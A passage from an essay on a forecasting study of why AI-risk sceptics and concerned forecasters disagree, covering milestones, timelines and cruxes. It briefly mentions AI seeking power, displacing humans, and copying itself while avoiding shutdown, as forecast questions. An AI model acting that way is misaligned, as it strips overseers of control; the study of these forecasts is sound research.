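The gap between the two groups shrank by about five points, nearly all because the concerned group became less worried. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the large gap that remained, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

#### The choice of milestone

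Whether timelines explain the gap depends almost entirely on which milestone we use. One milestone was "powerful AI", meaning AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median probability that it would arrive by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. The sceptics' timeline was, if anything, slightly earlier, so timelines for this milestone explain none of the gap. Assuming that a catastrophe requires powerful AI, the risk if it arrives by 2100 was about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group.

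Rosenberg and colleagues also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

If we assume that each group expected a constant yearly chance of displacement from 2023, the medians give rough probabilities of displacement by 2100 of 12% for the sceptics and 91% for the concerned group. The table splits the gap in risk using the same method as for the 2022 tournament, averaging the results from the two orders of substitution.

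| Milestone | Sceptics' chance by 2100 | Concerned group's chance by 2100 | Share of the risk gap due to timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI | 90% | 88% | About zero |
| AI displaces humans as the main force | 12% (implied) | 91% (implied) | 46% |

The 46% is very uncertain. Timelines account for 0.8 of the 19.9 points in one order and 17.4 in the other. The result also depends on the assumed 12%. If the sceptics instead put the chance of displacement by 2100 at about 0.5%, their conditional risk would be about as high as the concerned group's, and timelines would explain the whole gap.

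The date people give for the second milestone, displacement, depends on how dangerous they think AI is, so it doesn't necessarily reveal the true importance of timelines. Some participants might have welcomed a world run by AI, but displacement is still much closer to the feared outcome than powerful AI is. To give a date for it, people have to decide whether AI will seek power, whether people will hand power over, and whether anyone could take it back. A sceptic who expects AI to stay under human control will give a very late date for that reason alone.

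Mowshowitz lists several events that people may be timing when they discuss AI, from the first system with a particular ability, through AI taking over research, the point of no return and a visible takeover, to everybody's death. Timelines will appear to explain more of the disagreement about risk when the milestone is closer to the catastrophe, because a forecast of when everybody dies is almost the same as a risk estimate.

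The groups still disagree about how much time will separate the two milestones. Some sceptics thought that AI would need strong physical abilities before it could do severe harm, and that a "long tail" of tasks would continue to require people. Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of disagreement: how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in every relevant domain, how often AI will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The Forecasting Research Institute says it still needs to find out when the sceptics expect superintelligence. That date would be a better test than displacement, because displacement depends on who is in charge as well as on what AI can do.

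A less formal debate in November 2026 had a similar structure. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at more than 50%, while the AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Both thought the difference was fairly small. They also disagreed about how well such AI would treat people, and agreeing on the date would not have resolved that disagreement.

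### Why one question could close only 5% of the gap

Participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their risk estimates the most. Most of the questions would have an answer by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much a question's answer would, on average, change one person's estimate (its value of information) and the distance between two people's estimates (its value of discrimination).

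They illustrate the first measure with a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happens, her estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, her estimate rises to 29.7%. The weighted average of the two is

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

Her possible estimates after learning the answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, have to average out to her current estimate. If she expected the answer to make her less worried on average, she should already be less worried.

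The same rule makes it hard to find a question whose answer would narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. If both give the event in question the same probability, neither expects their forecast to move on average, so the expected gap stays the same unless one answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two. For the expected gap to shrink, they usually have to disagree about how likely the event is. In the invented example below, the event is that testers find a dangerous ability in an AI model.

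| | Chance that testers find it | Risk if they do | Risk if they don't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 60% | 27% | 22% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Suppose the true chance is halfway between their forecasts, at 40%. The concerned forecaster's estimate will then fall to 24% on average, because the discovery is less likely than she thinks. The sceptic's will rise to 0.3%. The expected reduction in the gap is

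(0.60 − 0.40) × (27 − 22) + (0.40 − 0.20) × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1.1 points

The reduction is about 4% of the original 24.8 points. The two forecasters disagree strongly about what testers will find, but neither would change their risk estimate much in response, so the reduction is small.

The question in the study that would do most to bring the two sides together asked whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5%. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned participants would be somewhat reassured if several more years passed without one.

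The institute thinks that two people who disagree this much probably have no single question that would settle their dispute, because if one existed they would already disagree less. Several related questions together might reduce the disagreement more, but the study did not measure how the answers would be correlated. The five per cent figure is an average across both possible answers, so one answer could change people's views by more.

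Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were not strong cruxes. This is some evidence that timelines were not the main source of the disagreement, because fast progress by 2030 should bring people's dates forward. But the evidence is limited, since both sides were already about 90% confident of powerful AI by 2100, and fast progress could raise that probability only a little.

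The most informative questions for the concerned participants were mostly about alignment, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat such a change as a sign that their peers had learned something important, but their response could also reflect a wish to agree with their peers.

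### What the debate can show about cause

The two groups in the debate gave powerful AI nearly the same chance of arriving this century, but after eight weeks of discussion their risk estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. Most of the disagreement about risk among these 22 people must therefore come from something other than whether they expect powerful AI by 2100.

The study can't show why the groups disagreed, because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited people who already held opposing views and did not randomly assign anyone to a belief or an argument. The groups differed in training, social circle and perhaps temperament. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and the concerned participants from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The concerned participants also put more trust in long theoretical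 arguments. But a reader of the institute's summary pointed out that this is a general difference in outlook only if they reason the same way about other subjects. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory.

The study also had no comparison group that made forecasts twice without debating in between, so even the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% is hard to interpret. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to increased attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Those three seem to have become less worried because they expected a better response to the risk, whether or not their timelines had changed.

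To test the causal claim directly, researchers could randomly assign sceptics to study either the evidence for early AGI or an unrelated topic for the same number of hours, then measure everyone's timelines and risk estimates again. If the first group adopted earlier dates and became more worried than the second, the evidence about timing would be the likely cause. The material would have to avoid arguments about how AI might behave, which is difficult because the best evidence for early AGI is often a demonstration of what AI can already do.
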